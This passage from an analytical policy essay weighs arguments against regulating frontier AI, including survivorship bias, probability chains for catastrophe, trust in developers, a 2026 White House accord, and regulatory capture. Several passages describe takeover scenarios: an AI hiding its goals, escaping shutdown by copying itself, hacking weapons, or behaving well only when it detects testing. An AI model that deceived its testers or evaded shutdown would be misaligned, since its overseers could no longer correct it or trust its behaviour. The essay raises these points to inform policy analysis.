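- If each danger has a 20% chance, about 107 survive.

Every survivor in either group has come through all ten dangers, so survivors in the dangerous group see the same perfect record as those in the safer one. Survival is more common in the safer group, but philosophers disagree about how much comfort survivors can take from that.

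The distortion is much smaller for disasters that leave most people alive. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and both that fact and several near misses are real evidence about nuclear war. For catastrophes of the size that statutes cover, the record includes many industrial accidents that each killed more than 50 people.

Some dangers also passed because people acted on the warnings, as governments did when they restricted the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. Others passed even though the official reassurance was poor. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examines the fear that a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might set off a global disaster. The US government approved the experiments partly because of an analysis whose treatment of risk the paper considers gravely flawed. The physicists revised the analysis, but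 as far as the paper's author knew, the laboratory never sought approval again. The collider harmed nobody, so any list of past scares would count it as a false alarm, despite the flaws in the analysis used to approve it.

### A long chain of doubtful steps

Many sceptics point out that several things would have to go wrong before an AI could destroy humanity. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, and so would have reason to keep them alive until the whole economy ran without human labour. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues,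 2025) calls these opportunities to intervene "checkpoints".

The arithmetic seems to favour the sceptics. Suppose a catastrophe needs five steps, each with a 50% chance:

1. Someone builds AI that is more capable than people.
2. Its goals conflict with theirs.
3. Its developers fail to detect the conflict.
4. It gains control of money, machines or weapons.
5. People fail to shut it down.

The chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

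This calculation is correct only if the steps are independent, or if each 50% is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. Here the steps are linked, because an AI that is more capable than people and has goals worth hiding would be harder to test, better at acquiring resources and harder to shut down. If the last three steps each had an 80% chance once the first two had happened, the chance of all five would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 13%.

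There may also be several routes to disaster. Suppose there are three, which share the first step but are otherwise independent. Once that step has happened, each route has a 0.5 × 0.8³, or 25.6%, chance of ending in disaster, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.744³, or about 59%. The first step has a 50% chance, so the overall chance of disaster is about 29%.

| | One route | Three routes |
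|---|---|---|
| All five steps at 50% | 3% | 9% |
| Last three steps at 80% | 13% | 29% |

Links between steps can also lower the total. If an early failure frightened governments into acting, the later steps would become less likely. This is probably the best version of the sceptics' argument. But multiplying the steps' probabilities is a method that is easy to abuse. Someone who lists ten steps at 70% each also gets about 3%, and someone who lists five things that must all go right for humanity to stay safe, at 50% each, can argue that the chance of safety is only about 3%.

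Swoboda and colleagues think that most of the checkpoints would fail against a superintelligence, which could hack into weapons systems, persuade people to help it and copy itself before anyone could shut it down. This follows almost directly from their definition of superintelligence, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible. They have better evidence that the earlier checkpoint, people deciding not to build it, might fail. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and when an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause, no leading company joined. By then Schmidt was also calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking more of malicious users than of superintelligence.

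### Limits on what intelligence can do

The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that an AI could accomplish much in the physical world. In an early 2024 post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he argued that people who fear AI overrate intelligence. A computer can master Go because both players see the whole board and the rules never change, but nobody has such complete information outside the game. The economist Friedrich Hayek observed that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, so no central planner can gather it. Ball expects a superintelligence to face the same problem, along with scarce resources and an uncertain future.

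To harm people on a large scale, an AI would need drones, explosives or viruses, and it would have to get them through industrial and legal systems that people run. Ball thinks that people would notice at some point and could then destroy the data centres it ran on, with help from other AI systems. He also expects the market to favour safe systems, because businesses won't risk money on unpredictable ones.

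Pinker makes the related point that an intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answers that each generation of models has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' test scores. That is a good answer to anyone who denies that a machine could be more intelligent than people overall. But it doesn't show that such a machine could skip experiments, some of which take time however intelligent the experimenter is, because cells, for example, need time to grow.

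Physical limits make it hard for an AI to overpower humanity by itself. They are less reassuring about an AI that helps a person to do harm, or one that does its damage through computer networks. The economics writer Noah Smith became more worried for roughly this reason. Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, called the consequences of superintelligence "utterly unknowable", at least at first sight, and said he wasn't very afraid that it would destroy humanity. He compared people to ants trying to guess, millions of years ago, what humans would do to their anthills. (The comparison isn't very comforting, given what humans do to anthills.)

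About two months later, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith wrote that he was much more worried about a catastrophe than he had been in 2023. He had argued then that language models could do little harm because they could only talk to people, and had overlooked that they could also write and run code. He now most fears that a terrorist will use AI to design viruses and then hack automated laboratories to produce them. He doesn't know whether this is possible. He still thinks a robot uprising is some way off, because for years AI will need people to act for it in the physical world.

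Pinker has also given some ground, admitting that he underestimated language models and did not expect companies to release products so recklessly, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026). He still calls talk of extinction exaggerated, but he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously and wants independent oversight. Alexander, by contrast, has lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from 33% in 2023 to 20% in June 2026. Pinker's admission about reckless releases counts against Ball's confidence in the market. So does the July attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were still in testing, where no customer could reject them for being unreliable. Ball still rejects the label "doomer" in his 2026 essay *2023*, though he writes that the stakes have grown.

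### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

In 2024 Ball called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely", but he still wanted the federal government to know where the largest data centres were and roughly what they were doing. That position is consistent with Price's "big bang, low bar" principle, which is that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors, for example, investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test.

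With the invented figures, disclosure duties are worth their cost if the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is above 0.2% a year. A 3% chance spread over 30 years is about 0.1% a year, half of that threshold. But if the catastrophe is extinction, counted as a thousand times worse, the threshold drops to 0.0002% a year, and the same 0.1% chance is about 500 times higher than it needs to be.

Price suggests using the accident rate of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. This limit is hard to apply to a technology that people develop once, because it has no obvious equivalent of a flight. Price also considers the objection that his principle would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. He answers that many leading AI scientists are worried and that the probabilities they give are far from tiny.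 This answer won't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, because they don't trust those probabilities.

But very low estimates also need support. One reader told Ball that a figure below 1 in 10,000 would require great confidence, which is hard to justify when, as Ball says, nobody fully understands how these models work. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) recommends that risk assessors account for this uncertainty by including in their estimates the chance that their own theories or calculations are wrong.

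### Distraction from present harms

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru both complained that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. This complaint doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. Officials have limited time, and AI systems already spread misinformation, invade people's privacy and treat some groups unfairly. The critics add that stories about all-powerful machines attract investment and give technology executives a leading voice in policy, which they can use to steer regulation towards systems that don't exist yet.

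Swoboda and colleagues found these claims largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk but signed laws against deepfakes. Public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, and organisations working on it kept their funding. The researchers accept that there may be some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction.

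This evidence is suggestive at best. It consists mostly of examples from 2023 and 2024, and one of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause. The California veto no longer helps their case much, because the state passed a law on catastrophic risk the following year. The evidence also doesn't show what legislators would have done with the time they spent on extinction. Price replies, more practically, that good regulation has to deal with both kinds of harm. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, could cover a discriminatory model as well as one that helped somebody build a weapon. But a committee with time for only one bill may still have to choose which kind of harm to address.

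*Prospect*'s *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a newer version of the complaint. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The article objects that journalists treated industry insiders as the natural experts and ignored outside critics, which let the industry set the terms of the debate. That may be a fair criticism of the coverage, but it has little bearing on whether Coxon is right.

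The record, the chain of steps and the physical limits are reasons to think a catastrophe is unlikely. Anyone who relies on them should be able to say roughly how unlikely, and should reconsider when the evidence changes, as Smith did. Distraction, deBoer's demand for proof and Cowen's claim that nobody can stand still are reasons to give the danger little weight even if it is not small. A legislator can tell which kind of argument she is hearing by asking what the speaker would do if the chance were 10%. Ball has said that convincing evidence would change his views. Someone who would still do nothing at 10% needs a reason other than the danger being remote.

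## The case from trust in developers, institutions and outcomes

People who expect AI companies to build dangerous systems may still see no need for a law if they trust someone or something to prevent great harm. Trust here means relying on them to prevent the harm without checking that they will. Some people trust the developers, some trust institutions such as courts and markets, and some expect technological change to turn out well, as it usually has.

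### How trust differs from prediction

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier separates trust from mere reliance using the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could set their clocks by his daily walk. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been late and annoyed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he never walked for their sake. On Baier's account, when we trust people we rely on their good will and leave them some freedom to decide how to look after something we care about. That freedom also lets them harm it.

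The political theorist Russell Hardin treats trust as closer to prediction. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argues that one person trusts another when she believes he has reasons of his own to take her interests seriously, usually because he wants their relationship to continue. A regular customer has more reason than a passing tourist to trust a mechanic not to invent repairs, because the mechanic wants her to come back. On Hardin's account, a legislator would ask whether a company's leaders would lose by harming the public. That is easier to investigate than whether they care about the public, which is the question Baier's account raises.

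Onora O'Neill, also a philosopher, argues in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC lectures, that our aim should be to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest, rather than to increase trust. To tell them apart, we need evidence we can assess. In this spirit, trust is warranted when evidence shows that the trusted party is both able and motivated to do what people rely on it to do. But O'Neill also opposed endless inspection, because she thought targets and audits had led many professionals to serve the auditors at the expense of patients and pupils.

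Trusting without checking is often rational, because checking takes money and time. A check that is certain to catch a breach of trust is worth, at most, the chance of a breach multiplied by the loss. If there is a 1% chance that a builder will cheat a customer out of $1,000, she shouldn't pay more than $10 to check his work. But if the chance is still 1% and the loss is $1 trillion, a check that prevented it would be worth up to $10 billion. So the expense of checking becomes a weaker reason not to check as the possible loss grows.

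Some cooperation also depends on trust. A pilot who reports her own near miss has to trust the aviation authority not to punish her, and without such reports the authority would learn much less about what goes wrong. Checking can't go on forever either, because anyone who hires an inspector must trust that inspector or hire a second one to check the first.

### Developers with a lot to lose

Trump's reason for trusting the developers is that "they understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Aalok Mehta, who directs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and used to work on AI policy at Google, explained in an interview why they might (WBOI, 2026, *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders*). He pointed out that companies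 want users all over the world, and that polls in the United States and Europe find people very sceptical of AI. A company that wants customers therefore has to convince them that its product is safe. He added that many people at these companies are sincerely worried, partly because they see models more advanced than any the public has used.

This is Hardin's kind of trust, and developers have a large interest in avoiding disaster. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public sets out a path to a value above $2 trillion. In the same prospectus, the company warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company in that position has more to lose than any government inspector does, and its executives would also die in a human extinction.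 It also knows its models better than an inspector does.

But a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, including the loss of the developer's entire value. A safeguard that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $100 billion to society and $10 billion to the shareholders. If it costs $30 billion, it is worthwhile for society but not for the shareholders. A conscientious chief executive might pay for it anyway, but the public would then be relying on her good will, as in Baier's account, rather than on her interests.

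An executive who fears a system may still see little point in holding back if she thinks a competitor will build it next month. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that a race between developers was driving unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. Amodei, one of the people the public might trust, seems to agree that good intentions are not enough. According to Nautilus, he wrote in September that the most effective way to slow development until safeguards caught up would be to regulate every frontier developer in the country, which would include his own company.

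Customers can also reward only the safety they see. Baier suggests testing a relationship of trust by asking whether it would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. A company whose reputation depended on keeping its engineers' warnings secret would fail that test. Even a developer with a clean record has an incentive to hide such warnings, though whether any developer has done so is a separate question of fact.

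### The White House Accord

The most prominent attempt to base policy on trust in developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump posted the one-page document on his social network on 29 September 2026 after a lunch with technology executives. He signed it with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Palantir sent representatives to the meeting, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), but neither company signed.

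The accord makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely and sets out four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording. On 3 December the White House announced target dates, CNA reported.

| Layer | What the company should do | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
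| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and the auditors, and see that the company fixes what they find | Meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord contains no penalties. When a reporter asked whether it was binding, Trump said he thought it was "morally binding". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu.

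Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the joint commitment in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. There is a good case for that view. Six rival companies, some of whose leaders dislike each other, accepted the same list of controls on the same day, and they could start work without waiting for Congress. The text also allows for Congress turning the steps into law, in which case legislators will be able to see which of them worked.

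The accord may be partly enforceable, even though it is voluntary. Mehta explained that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and that a company may be deceiving its customers if it publicly promises something and doesn't do it. But the FTC would have to show that the company had broken its promise, and the accord's wording makes this difficult. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government, objects that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could prove a breach of them.

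The objection is a little too strong, because the accord also contains the statement that the companies "are committed to doing this". An FTC lawyer could build a stronger argument on that sentence, but would still have to define "robust internal controls". Luiza Jarovsky, an expert on AI regulation quoted by Nautilus, points out that the accord neither defines these controls nor proposes a way to measure them.

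Critics have mostly objected to how much the companies get to decide. Wheeler (2026) at the Brookings Institution complains in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to establish standards. The December timetable doesn't resolve Wheeler's objection, because it sets deadlines for the standards but doesn't specify what they must contain.

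The arrangement also differs from how the government treats other dangerous products. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, points out that Boeing cannot certify its own planes as ready to fly. He finds the accord very similar to the voluntary commitments President Joe Biden obtained from many of the same companies in 2023, except that the companies have now agreed to let outside experts work inside them and raise the alarm. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the people who drafted it knew voluntary promises would not be enough. That was why, Buchanan said, Biden followed the pledge with an executive order, which Trump later overrode.

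The accord falls short of O'Neill's test because outside audits can make trust warranted only for people who learn the findings. The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the accord's four layers requires the company to publish anything. The accord therefore gives the directors a better reason for confidence than it gives the public, although Zuckerberg said it should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended.

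### Institutions that correct mistakes

The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, trusts the society around AI companies and doesn't ask anyone to trust the companies in particular. His 2024 essay is subtitled "Just Relax". The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints its conclusion but takes a somewhat more worried view.

Cochrane is answering another economist, Daron Acemoglu, who warned that disrupting complex social relations can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences, and that it would be risky to leave the protection of our institutions to technology entrepreneurs. Cochrane accepts that the consequences are unforeseeable, but draws the opposite conclusion. If nobody can foresee them, regulators can't prevent them. He grants that AI is not perfectly safe and that some of the changes will be for the worse. People will adapt "as we always have",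 through competition and the rule of law, while the media, universities and the rest of civil society help to find and fix problems as they occur. (He also fears what regulators would do with the power to prevent them, which is part of the case that regulation is the greater danger.)

Suppose, for example, that a company sells an AI system that sometimes recommends a harmful dose of medicine. Doctors notice that patients are falling ill, and a newspaper reports it. Hospitals switch to a rival's product, injured patients sue, and the company's insurer raises its premiums. The legislature may then ban automatic prescriptions. Nobody had to predict the fault, and everyone who responded knew more about it than a regulator could have known before the product went on sale. A similar process has begun after the July attack on Hugging Face. A legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over the attack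 on the day of the White House lunch.

Hardin would hesitate to call this trust, because he doubted that citizens know enough about the motives of the people who run institutions to trust them in his sense. At most, citizens can be confident that institutions will keep behaving as they have. That confidence is reasonable for faulty products, since courts have dealt with thousands of them, but much less reasonable for a kind of failure that no court has seen.

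Cochrane's method also works only if somebody notices the problem. Doctors can see that patients are ill, but a journalist can't see that a model tried to deceive its testers, because the testing happens inside the company. Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would therefore help the institutions he relies on. Neither requires an official to foresee what AI will do, so his argument from unforeseeable consequences doesn't count against them. He wants "a government of rights, not of permissions", which rules out requiring a licence to release a model more clearly than it rules out requiring a company to report what the model did.

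Legislatures are among the institutions that correct mistakes, so a senator who votes against every AI bill because institutions will deal with problems as they arise is partly relying on legislators, including herself, to act. Once a problem has arisen, the bill she is voting on may be the correction she expected.

### Trust in how things turn out

Cochrane ends with "It's going to be great." This is a stronger claim than saying that mistakes get corrected, because a society could correct its mistakes and still end up worse off. He is probably thinking of the long record of technological change, which no one was in charge of. Electricity, vaccines and mechanised farming all frightened people or put them out of work, but most of their descendants live longer and richer lives.

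*Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses how far to trust a process that no one is in charge of. Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" to describe the outlook of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. A deep atheist doubts that God exists, and also doubts that nature or intelligence tends towards what is good on its own. Evolution produced parasites as well as parental love. A more intelligent mind is better at getting what it wants, but it may not want anything good. On this view, the future will go well only if somebody steers it or we are lucky.

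The economist Robin Hanson is far more comfortable with unguided change. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) he treats advanced AI systems as something like our descendants. Human generations have always lost control of the future to successors with different values, and he sees much of the fear of AI as a fear of that process. He expects competition, trade and law to keep regulating behaviour largely as they do among people today.

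This disagreement is partly about probability and partly about value. If AI systems with strange aims eventually replaced humanity, Yudkowsky would count it as a catastrophe, while Hanson might count it as one more change of generations. So whether someone is relaxed about the outcome depends partly on which outcomes she would regret. Two people could agree that humans have a 20% chance of being replaced and still disagree about whether that is a 20% chance of disaster. Their difference matters much less for a statute about attacks that kill 60 people, because nobody sees deaths from terrorism as one generation replacing another.

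Mistrust of unguided processes doesn't automatically support regulation, either. In *An even deeper atheism*, a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith asks why someone so suspicious of nature and machines should trust human beings. If good values are fragile, other people's values may go wrong too, including those of whoever guides the process. Someone with this mistrust should therefore want checks on regulators as well as companies.

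### How trust lowers a risk estimate

People who agree about the technology can still give very different estimates of the risk of catastrophe, depending on how much they trust developers and institutions. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer builds a system capable of causing a catastrophe. To cause one, the system must get past the developer's own tests, an outside auditor, and officials who can shut it down after release. Each of these safeguards fails 10% of the time.

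- With no safeguards, the chance of catastrophe is 20%.
- If the safeguards fail independently, it is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02%.
- If the tests fail 10% of the time, but the auditor and the officials each fail half the time once the earlier safeguards have failed, it is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%.

The last figure, 0.5%, is 25 times the one before it, 0.02%. If these were yearly chances of the $1 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example, 0.02% would be too low to justify even disclosure duties, which were worth their cost only above 0.2%. A 0.5% chance would easily justify disclosure duties but fall just short of justifying audits.

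Safeguards often fail together. A model that can detect testing may behave well for both the developer and the auditor. An auditor who works from the company's own logs will miss anything the logs leave out. The accord's layers have this weakness, because the internal team and the auditor both assess the company's controls, and the board committee acts on what they report. If everyone is looking for the wrong thing, the four layers may not protect much better than a single layer would.

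An auditor's overall record might not show that it tends to miss the same dangerous systems as the developer. Suppose the developer misses 10% of dangerous systems, and the auditor misses half of those but only about 5.6% of the ones the developer caught. The auditor still misses about 10% overall (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.056 ≈ 0.1), the same rate as an auditor that misses 10% regardless of what the developer caught. To tell which kind of auditor this is, someone would have to look at the cases the developer got wrong.

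Even a small doubt about independence makes the low estimate much too low. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the safeguards are independent and a 10% chance that they are linked, as in the example, should put the chance of catastrophe at 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 0.5%, or about 0.07%. That is more than three times the estimate for safeguards known to be independent, and most of it comes from the chance that they are linked.

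### When trust is evidence and when it replaces evidence

A trusted person's word can be good evidence about a risk. Suppose there is the same 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the developer announces that it is safe. How much this should reassure anyone depends on what the developer would have said if the model were dangerous.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 800 are safe and 200 are dangerous. A careful developer that calls 95% of the safe models safe, but only 10% of the dangerous ones, would call 760 safe models and 20 dangerous ones safe. The chance that a model it calls safe is dangerous would be 20 out of 780, or about 2.6%. For a careless developer that calls 95% of the models safe whether or not they are, that chance would be 20%, even though the two companies might issue identical press releases.

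A developer's refusal to release a model can be a reason to trust the developer. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. An optimist can fairly say this makes the company's other releases more reassuring, since it doesn't call every model safe. But one refusal doesn't show how many dangerous models the company has released, and outsiders can't work that out without seeing the test results.

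Someone who is reassured by a developer's announcement about a model, with no idea what the developer would have said if the model were dangerous, is relying on trust instead of evidence. Her low estimate of the risk then reflects her attitude to the company. Her reasoning can also be circular. If she trusts the safeguards because no catastrophe has happened, and expects no catastrophe because she trusts the safeguards, neither belief supports the other.

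There are also reasons to trust that have nothing to do with evidence. A father who isn't sure that his teenage daughter is reliable may still leave her in charge of the house for a weekend, hoping that the responsibility will make her more reliable. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. A "morally binding" accord might work in the same way, if executives who have made a public promise feel more obliged to keep it. But the father's hope shouldn't affect his estimate of the chance of a party, and he can take the risk because the worst likely result is minor damage to the house.

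How much risk a society can take while trusting itself to correct its mistakes depends on whether the damage can be repaired. It can learn from a faulty product or a day-long power cut, but not from its own extinction. If extinction has a 1% chance each year, the chance that it happens within 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, and people will have no earlier human extinctions to learn from in lowering the annual risk.

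Those who trust institutions can reply that smaller failures will come first and give warning. This is a reasonable hope, and the attack on Hugging Face may be such a warning. But these warnings help only if the large failure resembles the small ones and people find out about the small ones in time to act. According to Sanger, the developers discovered virtually all of this year's incidents after the fact.

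## The case that regulation is the greater danger

Someone who distrusts AI companies can still oppose regulating them if she distrusts the state more. She can oppose a law because she thinks it would do more harm than it prevented, without believing that developers are careful or that a catastrophe is unlikely. People who hold this view give several separate reasons, and a legislator can accept some and reject the rest.

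### What officials can know in advance

Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He thinks people should be free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that narrow laws should deal with specific abuses, according to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) urged a House working group to hold off on AI rules for a time. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

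The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that the approach of the European Union's AI Act suits older AI systems but not large language models. The Act sorts applications by how risky officials expect them to be and imposes stricter duties on the riskier ones. An official can list the ways a credit-scoring program might treat borrowers unfairly, but a language model's risks are harder to list because the same model can write a recipe, a contract or a computer virus. The institute prefers rules for particular applications.

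Early rules do misfire. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a milder one based on notices. Thierer, writing in Reason, called the original law a cautionary tale. The privacy group EPIC disagrees and complains that the new law drops important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

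These objections count heavily against a law that tells developers how to build a safe model, because nobody in government knows how to build one. Like Cochrane's argument from unforeseeable consequences, they are weak against disclosure duties, which would leave officials better informed. Rules for particular applications also don't cover systems that are still in testing and have no application yet, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

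Dean Ball seems to hold a middle position. In September 2025 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that superintelligence might come soon but that most proposals for governing it were premature. He preferred technical defences, private governance and measures that people are unlikely to regret however AI develops.

### Rules that protect the largest companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never let a new airline into the main American market.

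The investor Marc Andreessen uses Prohibition to explain how this could happen with AI. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was ruining the country, while bootleggers stood to get rich by selling it illegally. In AI, he says, the Baptists sincerely fear disaster and the bootleggers want protection from competitors. He says the problem with the bootleggers "is that they win" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

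In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Amodei rejected the charge. After Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down without asking for an antitrust exemption or a system of government approval. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he also disputes the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei suggested.

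The economic argument is that an audit costs roughly the same for any company, so it weighs more on small ones. If an audit costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 25% for a start-up that takes in $20 million. The usual reply is to exempt small developers. The FRONTIER Act would cover only companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so the start-up would pay nothing until it trained a model that large. If the training run cost $200 million, the audit would add 2.5%, which is a real cost but too small to be what keeps start-ups from competing with OpenAI.

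Government approval is harder for a start-up to budget for than an audit, because an official may take a year to decide. Large companies also have more lobbyists to send to that official. Townhall expects an approval process based on model size to favour Anthropic over start-ups for this sort of reason. The airline board, which decided who could enter the market, is a good precedent.

Distrust of self-interested companies can also be a reason for more regulation. Under the White House accord, the companies will write the standards themselves, so there is no regulator for them to capture. The political scientist David Karpf doesn't trust Amodei to set the industry's pace either. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's worries haven't led him to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank supervisors,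 but Karpf answers that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. If METR is too close to Anthropic, the government could choose the auditor instead. Motives also don't settle whether a law is good, so Andreessen's financial interest in light regulation, as an investor in AI companies, doesn't make him wrong.

Sacks would rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a defective product can sue its maker. This approach requires no advance approval, and the more harm a company does, the more it may have to pay. Europe has also moved toward product liability. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December, so victims won't have to show that the maker was careless.

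But Sacks's main example is a company whose model enables a damaging cyberattack, and the administration has asked Congress to limit developers' legal exposure in such cases. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that states not be allowed to penalise developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. If that covered lawsuits under state law, it would weaken the discipline that Sacks says makes an approval system unnecessary.

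### Powers that outlast the emergency

Roger Bate used to expect fears about AI to fade as fears about railways and bicycles had, but he says Covid changed his mind about institutions. His essay for the Brownstone Institute, a think tank known for opposing Covid lockdowns, is titled *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* and treats the pandemic as a test of how experts govern when they know little. He says that governments justified extreme measures with worst-case models and treated dissent as a moral failing. He adds that officials who had staked their reputations on a policy were then reluctant to admit a mistake, so emergency measures became long-term ones. He expects fear of AI to lead to permanent control over computing and research in the same way. The comparison is now popular enough to appear in a headline, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026).

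Bate argues that companies are easier to correct than governments, because a company that makes mistakes faces lawsuits and loses customers to competitors, whereas a government can claim a failure was necessary and keep the details secret. This argument has some merit, though governments also face courts and elections.

His essay doesn't say which Covid powers lasted or for how long. The United States did end its federal public health emergency in May 2023, though a critic of lockdowns can fairly say that more than three years was far too long. Colorado's AI law didn't last either. The state rewrote it within two years, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it.

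Covid also supports the opposite conclusion. Winter and Bullock, who accept that regulating AI will be unusually difficult, recall in *Radical Optionality* that epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed the virus as less common than flu. They explain that experts often fail to take exponential growth seriously until it is too late to respond well. So officials may have done too little in February and too much by the following winter, in both cases because they changed policy too slowly.

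If that is right, Bate has a reason to want some law before a disaster. Legislators who write rules in a calm year can add an expiry date, a right of appeal and a narrow definition of an emergency, which they probably won't do in the week after an attack. Bate himself cites Bostrom's warning about structures that governments create in moments of panic.

### Who would control powerful AI

Some critics of regulation fear tyranny as well as clumsy officials. If advanced AI is as powerful as its makers expect, whoever controls it could watch and coerce people on a scale no earlier government could manage. A law that concentrates that control might therefore cause a catastrophe of its own. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), by Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, describes the proposed halt as comprehensive government control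 over AI and advanced computing.

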